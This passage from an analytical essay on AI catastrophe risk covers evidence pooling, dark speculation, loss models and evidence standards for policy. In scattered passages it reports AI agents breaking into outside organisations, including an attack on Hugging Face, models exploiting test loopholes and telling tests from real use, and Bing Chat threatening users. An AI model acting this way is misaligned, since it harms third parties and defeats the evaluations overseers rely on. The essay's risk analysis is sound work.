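The two cannot both be right if there was only one killer. Dempster's rule, the original method for combining such evidence, discards the impossible case and divides the other weights by their total, 0.4. This gives 0.5 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for ignorance. The Belief in Mustard's guilt is therefore 0.5, and its Plausibility is 0.625. Yager's rule instead adds the impossible case's weight to ignorance, which rises to 0.65, and leaves Mustard at 0.2 and Plum at 0.15.

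Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when sources conflict strongly. The standard objection comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose 1986 paper Lohn cites. In the usual example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

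A defender of the rule can reply that the doctors' claims were at fault, because neither doctor admitted any ignorance and at least one was badly wrong. If we treat each doctor as 90% reliable and count the remaining 10% as ignorance, the same rule gives about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for a tumour and 5% for ignorance. Those figures are sensible, but the figure for a tumour is hard to rely on when a modest change in assumptions cuts it from 100% to 1%. Experts on AI catastrophe contradict one another about as strongly as these doctors.

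The combined estimate depends on what the experts mean by their numbers as much as on the rule used to combine them. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32, with 0 against it and 0.68 left as ignorance, because both experts have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.03 under Yager's. A planner who recorded only "15%" and "20%" would not know which calculation to use.

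Both rules also require the experts' evidence to be independent. Experts on AI risk have often read the same papers, so combining their opinions under these rules would count the same evidence more than once. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of weighted average, for such cases. He applies it to the same two experts, assuming that their remaining weight is evidence against catastrophe and that each is only 30% reliable. Their Beliefs are then 0.045 and 0.06, and the pooled figure is 0.052. Dempster's rule gives 0.078, higher than either expert's Belief, because it treats the second expert's opinion as new evidence.

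## Imagining harms that have not happened

Experts need a specific event to estimate, whatever rule a planner uses to combine their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues think the analysis of AI risk stalls at this point because nobody has yet described many of the harms that advanced systems could cause. Without a description of a harm, insurers cannot price it, laboratories cannot test for it, and governments cannot budget for it.

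Drug regulators rarely have to imagine harms that have not happened. When they suspect that a new medicine damages the liver, they mainly need to find out how often, because they already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems behind this knowledge. AI has nothing comparable. Insurers who cover cyberattacks at least have past claims, but their models rely almost entirely on them.

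Records of past losses also tend to make people underestimate how bad future losses could be. People often treat the worst loss so far as the worst possible, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. A complete record of cyber losses up to June 2026 would have contained nothing like the attack on Hugging Face in July.

The attacks of 11 September 2001, the usual example of a failure of imagination, show that imagining a harm is not enough to prevent it. Tom Clancy had already written a novel in which an airliner crashes into the US Capitol. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) reports that the FBI and the US aviation authority had also received warnings about aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they found the plot highly unlikely. No institution routinely took such descriptions, estimated the risk and passed the result to someone who could act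 on it. Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for doing this, which they call dark speculation.

### A car bomb in Atlanta

US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the federal government to share insurers' losses from large attacks. In one of its data requests, the programme that runs the scheme asked the larger insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded in central Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023 and spread radioactive caesium. The scenario specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind, which carried the contamination about 10 kilometres. Each insurer had to estimate what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment.

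No such attack had happened in Atlanta or any other city. Insurers could still answer, because the story was specific enough for them to look up which of their policies covered buildings and employers in the affected area. They would have found it much harder to say what an unspecified radiological attack would cost them.

The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent for dark speculation. Insurers in the exercise estimate how much an attack would cost, while Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely one is. Insurers can calculate the cost from addresses and medical bills. They have no similar records for estimating how often terrorists will build such a bomb, and the exercise provides no evidence that they can estimate this well.

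### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Writing a scenario turns an unimagined event into an imagined one, which becomes an observed one if it later happens. They assume that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it.

Two separate groups carry out the process. An agency, which could be a government office, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how often such an event will happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to the estimates for events that have already happened, publishes the scenario and the new total, and starts another scenario.

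Each scenario is a chain of events with identified actors. The most useful ones include at least one point where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. In an example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison, makes it in a laboratory and releases it on the New York subway. Among other interventions, the AI developer could watch for suspicious requests, and security agencies could check laboratories for the necessary materials. A planner can use these ideas even if she doesn't trust any estimate of the attack's probability.

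### The loss model

To show what speculation adds to a risk estimate, Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard model from insurance. Total losses up to time $t$ are

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each one. Catastrophes arrive at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and one catastrophe makes the next neither more nor less likely. If the average loss is $\xi$, the expected loss per year is $\lambda\xi$. Analysts can estimate both quantities for observed events by dividing the number of events by the number of years and averaging the losses. The full model also includes small everyday losses, which speculation leaves unchanged.

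An analyst who speculates adds the underwriters' estimates for each imagined risk $k$ to the estimate for observed events, $O$:

$$\hat{\lambda}_O\hat{\xi}_O+\sum_k\hat{\lambda}_k\hat{\xi}_k$$

An analyst who does not speculate formally might still notice part of each imagined risk. If she notices a share $\pi_k$, her estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda}_O\hat{\xi}_O+\sum_k\pi_k\hat{\lambda}_k\hat{\xi}_k$$

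Her estimate is therefore lower by $\sum_k(1-\pi_k)\hat{\lambda}_k\hat{\xi}_k$, which Carpenter and colleagues call her bias.

Suppose a country has had four serious data breaches in 20 years, with an average loss of $50 million. The agency then writes scenarios for three events that have never happened, and the underwriters price them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Event | Expected number per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
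|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach (observed) | 0.2 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Collapse of the power grid (imagined) | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Corruption of bank records (imagined) | 0.002 | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Engineered outbreak (imagined) | 0.0005 | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Total | | | $200 million |

An analyst who uses only the record of past harms expects to lose $10 million a year. One who would notice a fifth of each imagined risk expects to lose $48 million, and the formal process gives an estimate of $200 million.

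Including the imagined events raises the standard deviation of annual losses even more, from about $22 million for the data breaches alone to $2.6 billion, assuming events of each type always cost the same. A government that relied on the record would hold far too little in reserve. It would also see little reason to worry in its records, because even if the underwriters' estimates were exactly right, there is a 78% chance that none of the three imagined events would happen in 20 years.

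### When speculation improves the estimate

The calculation measures the other analyst's error against the speculator's own estimate rather than against actual losses. Carpenter and colleagues assume that someone who does not speculate cannot estimate the imagined risks better than someone who does. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume these average out to zero, so the errors make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

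If the underwriters are too pessimistic, speculation can make the estimate worse. Suppose they think the three imagined events are ten times as frequent as they really are. The true expected loss is then $29 million a year, so the estimate with speculation is $171 million too high, while the estimate from records alone is only $19 million too low. In general, if the underwriters put the imagined losses at $E$ and the true figure is $x$, the estimate with speculation is off by $E-x$ and the estimate from records alone is off by $x$. Speculation comes closer only when $x$ is more than half of $E$, which means the underwriters overstate the risk by less than a factor of two.

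Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios, but this is true only if the scenarios' probabilities are reasonably accurate. Such accuracy is hard to achieve for events that have never happened. Among forecasters who estimated the risk of a major outbreak, even the middle half gave estimates that differed by a factor of 200. The claim is easier to defend if being unprepared would do much more harm than preparing unnecessarily, because a planner might then prefer an estimate that is several times too high to one that omits the risk.

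Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate risk. The model averages scenarios about the same risk and adds together scenarios about different ones. Another power grid scenario with the same frequency and cost would leave the total at $200 million if the agency counts it as the same risk, but raise it to $300 million if the agency counts it as a new one. An agency could therefore raise its estimate by describing the same danger in different ways and counting each description as a separate risk.

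Real disasters may also come in clusters, since the discovery of one software flaw can lead to several attacks. One failure can also cause others, as when a power cut stops trains and disrupts financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the model can be adjusted for them. Without those adjustments, its estimates for the worst years will be too low, even if the average is right.

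Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because malicious people could learn from them and an AI system with harmful aims might use them to choose actions that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, but fewer outsiders could then check whether those scenarios make sense.

Separating writers from underwriters is meant to keep alarming stories from dominating the estimate. Suppose a regulator would halt a technology if expected losses passed $500 million a year, and a writer imagines a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the underwriters share the writer's alarm and give the catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year, it adds $1 billion to the estimate and the regulator halts the technology. If they examine the story and put the annual chance at 0.001%, it adds only $10 million.

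The underwriters still have to read the story, so they are not fully independent of the writer. They also have less reason to be careful than when they sell insurance, where they lose customers if they overprice a policy and money if they underprice it. They face neither loss when they answer a government questionnaire. The proposal therefore needs a trial, and Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

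### When "if" turns into "then"

Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) makes the best-known philosophical case against such speculation. He was writing about nanotechnology, which some people expected to make humans far more intelligent or even immortal. He noticed that they moved from "if this technology arrives" to "then we must prepare for it" and stopped asking whether it would arrive.

One of his examples concerns devices that let paralysed patients communicate through electrodes in the brain. Participants at a workshop noted that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. The projection was based on only two data points, but it was enough for people to move on to debating the ethics of machines that read thoughts.

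Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. People first checked whether the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody asked philosophers to work out the ethics of living under water. In later work with Arie Rip, described in *From Nano to Quantum*, he called for a "reality check" before ethical debate begins. This could include checking whether something that is physically possible is also technically feasible.

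Some of Nordmann's targets deserve his criticism more than others. He claims that people who hope to defeat ageing end up accusing doubters of complicity in murder, but the campaigner he cites, Aubrey de Grey, said only that he saw no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. Nordmann also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann found that alternative incredible in 2007, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel now gives answers that imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Human-level AI by that date looks much more plausible than it did, though Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it.

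A reply to Nordmann in the same journal a year later called the issue of speculation a red herring. It argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they were still deciding what to develop. It also argued that a scenario's likelihood should not by itself determine how much attention it gets, because under ordinary cost-benefit analysis we should already prepare for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

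This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore every improbable harm, but it depends on having a probability. Without one, a writer can always win the argument by making the imagined disaster larger. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion, and nobody can check whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Dark speculation at least requires someone other than the writer to supply the probability, which helps planners remember that an event has, say, a 0.1% chance of happening while they work through its consequences.

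A forecast with a number attached is not necessarily a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, once predicted with 90% confidence that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025. Montgomery and Nelson report that he later called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers.

### The biases of thinking in possibilities

When probabilities are unreliable, some planners set them aside and ask what could happen and how bad it would be. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls this possibilistic thinking. Montgomery and Nelson think it can help when officials would otherwise treat a small probability as zero. For example, Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal officials disagreed about what to do. Those lessons would be useful in any epidemic,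 even if no one ever released smallpox.

People may still form their own estimate of a scenario's probability when none is given. Officials who have studied a scenario tend to think it more likely than one they have not studied. If it frightens them, they may confuse being vulnerable to an attack with being likely to suffer one. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which the US government treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect the doctrine with the excessive fear of Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war.

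Concentrating on one scenario can also make other dangers worse. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planners who expect a surprise attack want missiles that can be launched within minutes, and such missiles are more likely to be launched by mistake.

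Montgomery and Nelson still see a use for scenarios in government. People already have stories about the future in their heads, and Montgomery and Nelson think it is better to examine those stories than to be influenced by them without noticing. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot. If his officials had written down the novel's assumptions, a biologist could have told them which ones were wrong.

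They advise planners to use a variety of scenarios, including ordinary ones, and to change as little as possible about the present. They also advise against assuming major breakthroughs or adversaries that adopt new technology perfectly. This makes scenarios more plausible, but in a fast-moving field it can exclude the events that matter. A planner who strictly followed their advice when they wrote in 2020 would have left out the attack on Hugging Face that AI agents carried out less than six years later, because no AI system could have done it at the time.

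A planner can write some scenarios that assume only AI's present abilities and others that assume measured trends continue for a stated number of years. Readers can then reject the assumption about progress without rejecting the rest of the scenario.

### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Every case of "criminals use an AI agent to find a flaw in a supplier's software and shut down the power grid" is also a case of "criminals shut down the power grid", so the first cannot be more likely than the second. It may still sound more likely because it explains how the criminals would do it.

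Long scenarios are especially misleading because each step can seem likely. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance of happening. A reader who finds every step convincing may still accept the conclusion.

Sceptics can also misread the arithmetic. The 35% is the chance of disaster by one route, and there may be others. If ten unrelated routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Finding a weak step in one route therefore reduces the total risk by at most that route's share.

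Many details in a scenario are not predictions. The terrorism scenario named a particular street corner in Atlanta so that insurers could calculate their losses. Nobody thought terrorists would choose that corner, and the probability of that exact attack was practically zero. This is a problem for dark speculation because its underwriters have to estimate both probability and cost from the same text. A specific story helps them estimate the cost, but they will underestimate the risk if they judge only that exact event, and may overestimate it if the details make the story seem more convincing than it is.

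In Carpenter and colleagues' model, more detail makes the loss estimates more precise and takes more work to write, but the model has no term for detail making an event seem more likely. The agency could reduce this problem by using two groups. One would estimate the chance of any radiological attack on an American city in a given year, without seeing the Atlanta scenario. The other would use the scenario to estimate the losses such an attack might cause.

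### Attention and self-interest

Nordmann's other main objection is that ethical concern is scarce and people waste it on imaginary futures when present technologies need attention. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply his argument to AI. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. The papers rarely discussed the infrastructure AI needs, the power of the large technology companies, or politics. Bareis and colleagues want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions under which AI is built and used.

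The review is good evidence about the academic literature, but weaker evidence about the case for taking the risk seriously. It covers only peer-reviewed papers found in a September 2024 search, although it acknowledges that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Much of the relevant technical work appears in those places or in companies' own reports. Finding weak arguments in many papers also does not refute the good arguments in others.

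The worry about attention is partly right, because legislatures have limited time and departments have limited budgets. But the same measure can sometimes address both present and speculative harms. Bareis and colleagues criticise, among other examples, SB 1047, a California bill that referred to catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill proposed mandatory safety testing and legal liability for developers, but the governor vetoed it. Two years later, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. Testing and liability are relevant to those ordinary break-ins too, whether or not the bill would have prevented them.

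A measure that helps only against an imagined harm competes with present problems for money, and the planner has to compare what each use of the money would achieve. A few people can usually write a scenario and estimate its cost in much less time than it takes to build a defence, so a planner can support a lot of speculation without taking much from present problems. The RAND scenarios became dangerous when planners shaped weapons and procedures around them.

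People who speculate may also gain from it. Bareis and colleagues argue that alarming claims about AI bring their authors attention, political influence and investment. A company that warns its product might be dangerously powerful is also promoting the product's power. Researchers have interests too. Carpenter acknowledges support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and Open Philanthropy has long funded work on the risks of advanced AI.

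Such interests are a reason to check a claim, but they do not show that it is false. Sceptics can have interests too, since companies that want to avoid regulation benefit when people dismiss the risks. Motives are also easy to get wrong. Bareis and colleagues name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into US policymaking, but he has publicly attacked the idea. A planner will usually learn more by asking whether people with opposing interests accept a particular step in the argument than by guessing why someone made the argument.

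### What speculation does in science

Scientists face a version of the same dispute about speculation. An older generation of philosophers, including Karl Popper, confined speculation to the context of discovery, in which scientists may think up hypotheses however they like, and separated this from the context of justification, in which they test them. Dark speculation divides the work similarly, with writers inventing scenarios and underwriters judging them.

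Currie reports that philosophers now doubt whether scientists can neatly separate inventing hypotheses from testing them. The evidence researchers collect depends on the hypotheses they have thought of, so a speculative idea can also influence the testing. Underwriters might likewise notice a gap in a scenario and ask questions that lead to a better one. This is a reason to let the two groups talk between rounds, although it does not show that the writer should choose the probability.

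In *Science and speculation*, Currie (2020) considers the situation scientists are in as well as the purpose of a speculation. A guess that would be irresponsible in a field with plenty of data may be the best way forward in one with almost none. Research on existential risk has almost no data because the events it studies are unprecedented. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie argues that progress in this research requires creativity, which the incentives of present-day science do not encourage.

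Speculation has benefits besides finding hypotheses. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out values people would otherwise overlook and let them ask questions nobody would otherwise raise. For example, someone who imagines an AI system that manages a hospital might ask, long before any hospital buys one, who could overrule it.

These arguments justify paying people to speculate and listening to the results. They give less support to acting on those results, because a false hypothesis can still be valuable to a scientist, but a planner may have already spent money acting on it. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that examples of idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations. This seems too strict for cheap and reversible measures. A planner who reads a plausible story about AI-designed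 poisons has reason to ask developers whether they monitor for requests to design them, even if nobody knows how likely the attack is.

### Telling useful speculation from idle speculation

A planner can therefore use a speculative claim without believing it, if the claim meets four conditions. It should describe how one event would lead to the next, so that specialists can look for the weakest step. It should identify a sign that people could observe before the harm occurred. Its author should be able to say what finding would count against it. And it should be relevant to a decision, so that someone would act differently if the claim became more or less credible.

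The table applies these requirements to three speculations about AI. The last one comes from the written explanations of forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

| Speculation | Mechanism | Early sign | Evidence against it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a terrorist make a poison | It supplies expertise he lacks | Suspicious requests to AI systems | Capable new models give novices no advantage in supervised trials | Whether to monitor requests and laboratory supplies |
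| AI agents attack outsiders during a test | Breaking in helps them complete or score well on the task | Attempts in simulations | Attempts stay rare as models become more capable | How to isolate and monitor tests |
| AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet | Computers run faster in the cold | Hard to name one | Hard to name any | Hard to name one |

The third speculation has a mechanism, but a mechanism alone is not enough. It could become more useful if its author identified a weaker version that would appear first, such as an AI system that damaged its surroundings to cool a data centre. Until then, a planner has nothing to watch for and no reason to treat it differently from the many other stories in which an AI system pursues a goal too far.

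The requirement to say what evidence would count against a claim is the easiest to evade, because an author can always say that the harm has not happened yet. It helps to ask authors what they expect to see by a given date, even if they cannot estimate when the catastrophe itself would happen. For example, someone who claims that more capable agents will attempt more attacks in simulations should say how large an increase she expects over the next year and agree to lower her estimate if it does not appear.

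## How much evidence to require before acting

Even when analysts have described a danger well and know what early signs to watch for, a government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it spends money or restricts anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to collect and hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

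Rules about computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which these rules do not count. But waiting is also dangerous, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month and a major law usually takes years.

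Waiting for more evidence may not produce it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. That summer's laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the novices' success rate, so it doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be cautious. They can also loosen a filter when better evidence arrives.

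### Standards of evidence in different fields

In medicine, evidence usually means randomised trials or careful observation of many patients. Economists also rely on theory and forecasts, because they can't randomly assign interest rates to countries. Security analysts often have to judge a threat before anyone has carried it out.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides evidence about the malicious use of AI into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can serve a given harmful purpose at all, which experts test by trying to misuse it. Performance is how well the system does so compared with other methods, and observed use is whether people actually use it that way. Developers can test plausibility before release, but a failed attempt proves little because a better prompt might have succeeded. Observed use is the most direct evidence, but it is available only after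 the misuse has begun, and criminals try to hide it.

A government that required evidence of AI being used in attacks before acting would always act after the first ones. That standard may be acceptable for fraud, where each case does limited damage and officials can learn from the early ones, but it is a poor one for an engineered epidemic.

In medicine, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so patients are not exposed to an unproven drug on the open market while evidence is gathered. AI companies can mostly release a model unless someone gives them a reason not to. Requiring trial-quality proof of harm before restricting AI would adopt medicine's high standard of evidence but place the burden of proof on those who want the restriction.

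### Predicting a harm that nobody has observed

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected to a solution that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He then asked a group of experts for advice.

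*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. Transformer makes the related point that a real catastrophe is the one kind of proof policymakers hope never to get.

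The nuclear example works because physicists understand the reaction and can calculate the energy it releases. Some predictions about AI have similar, though weaker, support. If an agent can complete an attack on a simulated company network, it is reasonable to expect agents to break into some real ones. No comparable theory or test shows whether people would lose control of a much more capable system. A prediction can count as evidence, but only if a well-tested theory or a realistic experiment supports it.

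The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the state's next bill, SB 53, much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". SB 53 became law and requires developers of the most advanced models to be open about their safety plans and to report serious incidents.

### Marginal risk as a standard

Evidence is most useful to officials when it is credible and shows where to intervene. Bommasani and colleagues recommend focusing on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial did this by comparing AI with the internet alone.

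The standard stops officials from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it. It can also help them find a better remedy. If AI helps with only one step in making a biological weapon, checking orders for synthetic DNA may stop attackers whether or not they use AI.

However, the answer depends on the starting point for comparison. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten new models raises the risk of some attack by 10% compared with the model before. Each increase might look acceptable, but after ten the risk is 2.6 times what it was. A planner can catch the total increase by comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year as well as with its predecessor.

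Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him and replies that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. If Casado's condition covers future systems, no government could fully meet it.

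### Why the available evidence may be one-sided

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring very strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is not a representative sample of the facts.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that caused it, so other developers could not learn from them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but finding out whether it describes that group in subtly worse terms than others takes more work.

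Unprecedented harms have no earlier cases to study. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if the chance of disaster had been 28% on every flight, a run of nine safe flights would still have happened about 5% of the time. Since there were warnings, Challenger supports using more kinds of evidence, but it isn't an example of acting without any.

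Much of the research also depends on the industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study that found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Companies have a legal reason to keep quiet about dangers, because a lawyer can use an engineer's email about one against the company in court. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns businesses about such documents.

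These biases can make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is. As Hiscott acknowledges, some AI leaders publicise the risks of their own products, perhaps to influence how governments regulate them. Researchers who look for dangerous abilities also get more attention when they find one. A planner who suspects bias cannot tell from that alone whether the true risk is higher or lower than the published estimate, so she should pay for independent evidence.

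### Do the tobacco and fossil fuel comparisons hold?

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco to the US Congress in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047.

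The similarity to the tobacco industry's argument shows that people can misuse calls for more evidence, but not that everyone who makes them is wrong. By 1965, researchers had spent years comparing death rates among smokers and non-smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry was disputing data that already existed. Nobody has such data on AI catastrophes, so a person who says the evidence is thin may be right.

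The comparison fits present harms better. AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images already have victims, although Bengio and colleagues say there is still limited systematic data on how common these harms are. The comparison also fits because companies can know more than the public. Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry's internal documents about climate change to argue for outside checks on what companies say, but stress that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

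Early research on the ozone layer is a closer precedent for harms that have never happened before. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, which led people to look for it. Those scientists could test the relevant chemistry in a laboratory, and forecasters of AI catastrophe mostly lack that advantage. Still, the case shows that a prediction can justify looking for a harm even when it does not yet justify a ban.

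In all these precedents, the warnings were right. To know how often waiting for evidence was a mistake, we would also have to count the false alarms, such as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 and the predicted flood of deepfakes in 2024. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, though Green had helped to run a campaign that demanded such proof.

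### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues were answering *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal policy" should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposals were vague and that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not refute its argument.

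The two sides are closer on the main point than the argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. The table groups their 15 goals by purpose.

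| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Building public expertise | Set up AI governance institutes |
| Knowing which systems exist | Register advanced models; document their intended uses and basic features; document computing power |
| Assessing danger | Require internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments and plans to reduce risks |
| Monitoring and control | Report on use after release, security measures, shutdown procedures and serious incidents; label AI-generated content |
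| Holding developers to account | Publish redacted documents; let courts compare developers' documents; protect whistleblowers |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and Britain and the United States one each.

Bommasani and colleagues, who argue for evidence-based policy, reach many of the same conclusions. They recommend public disclosure, independent evaluation with legal protection for the evaluators, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks governments to get more transparency and better reporting from developers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the case for transparency and reporting, because OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

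People still disagree about how much a government may do when the new evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Critics of process rules fear that paperwork requirements will gradually lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them, which is how evidence should influence policy. This is a good answer if officials interpret the information well, but they may not. For example, a report that a model passed a virology test could frighten people who don't know how few novices succeed in a laboratory.

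### The costs of restricting too early

Premature restrictions are especially harmful when they apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Bengio and colleagues describe how people with little money adapt these models to minority languages or specialised work. Hospitals and firms can run them without sending private data to another company, and outside researchers can study them for flaws. A ban on releasing such models would take these benefits from people who had done nothing wrong.

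Open models also complicate the claim that process rules impose little burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which seems right for a large company. But a duty to monitor how people use a model after release, though manageable for a company that runs the model on its own computers, is close to impossible to meet once people can download it. A law that required full monitoring would in effect ban open release without anyone having made the case for a ban. Lawmakers could avoid this by asking developers of open models to test them before release and report the incidents they learn about.

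One objection to open release is that users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. But the benefits are already visible and the worst harms are hypothetical, so an official who counts only what she can observe will tend to favour release.

The state also owes the people it restricts a justification. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a disputed probability of catastrophe is a weak basis for limiting someone's freedom. A duty to report incidents is much easier to justify, because even people who think AI catastrophe is impossible benefit from knowing about break-ins and fraud.

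### Comparing the cost with the loss

The simplest decision rule compares what a measure costs with what it can be expected to save. If a measure costs $C$ and would avert a share $r$ of a loss $L$ that has probability $p$, it is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would prevent 40% of the $500 billion in losses from a disaster. It would save $200 billion if the disaster happened, so it is worth adopting if the chance of disaster is above 1%. The $2 billion has to include public spending and everything else people give up, such as the benefits of research that the safeguard delays.

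Now suppose the planner knows only that the probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The table compares the safeguard with two other hypothetical measures against the same disaster.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Worth taking above | Net benefit at 0.1% | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $10 million | $20 billion | 0.05% | $10 million | $1.99 billion |
| Safeguard | $2 billion | $200 billion | 1% | −$1.8 billion | $18 billion |
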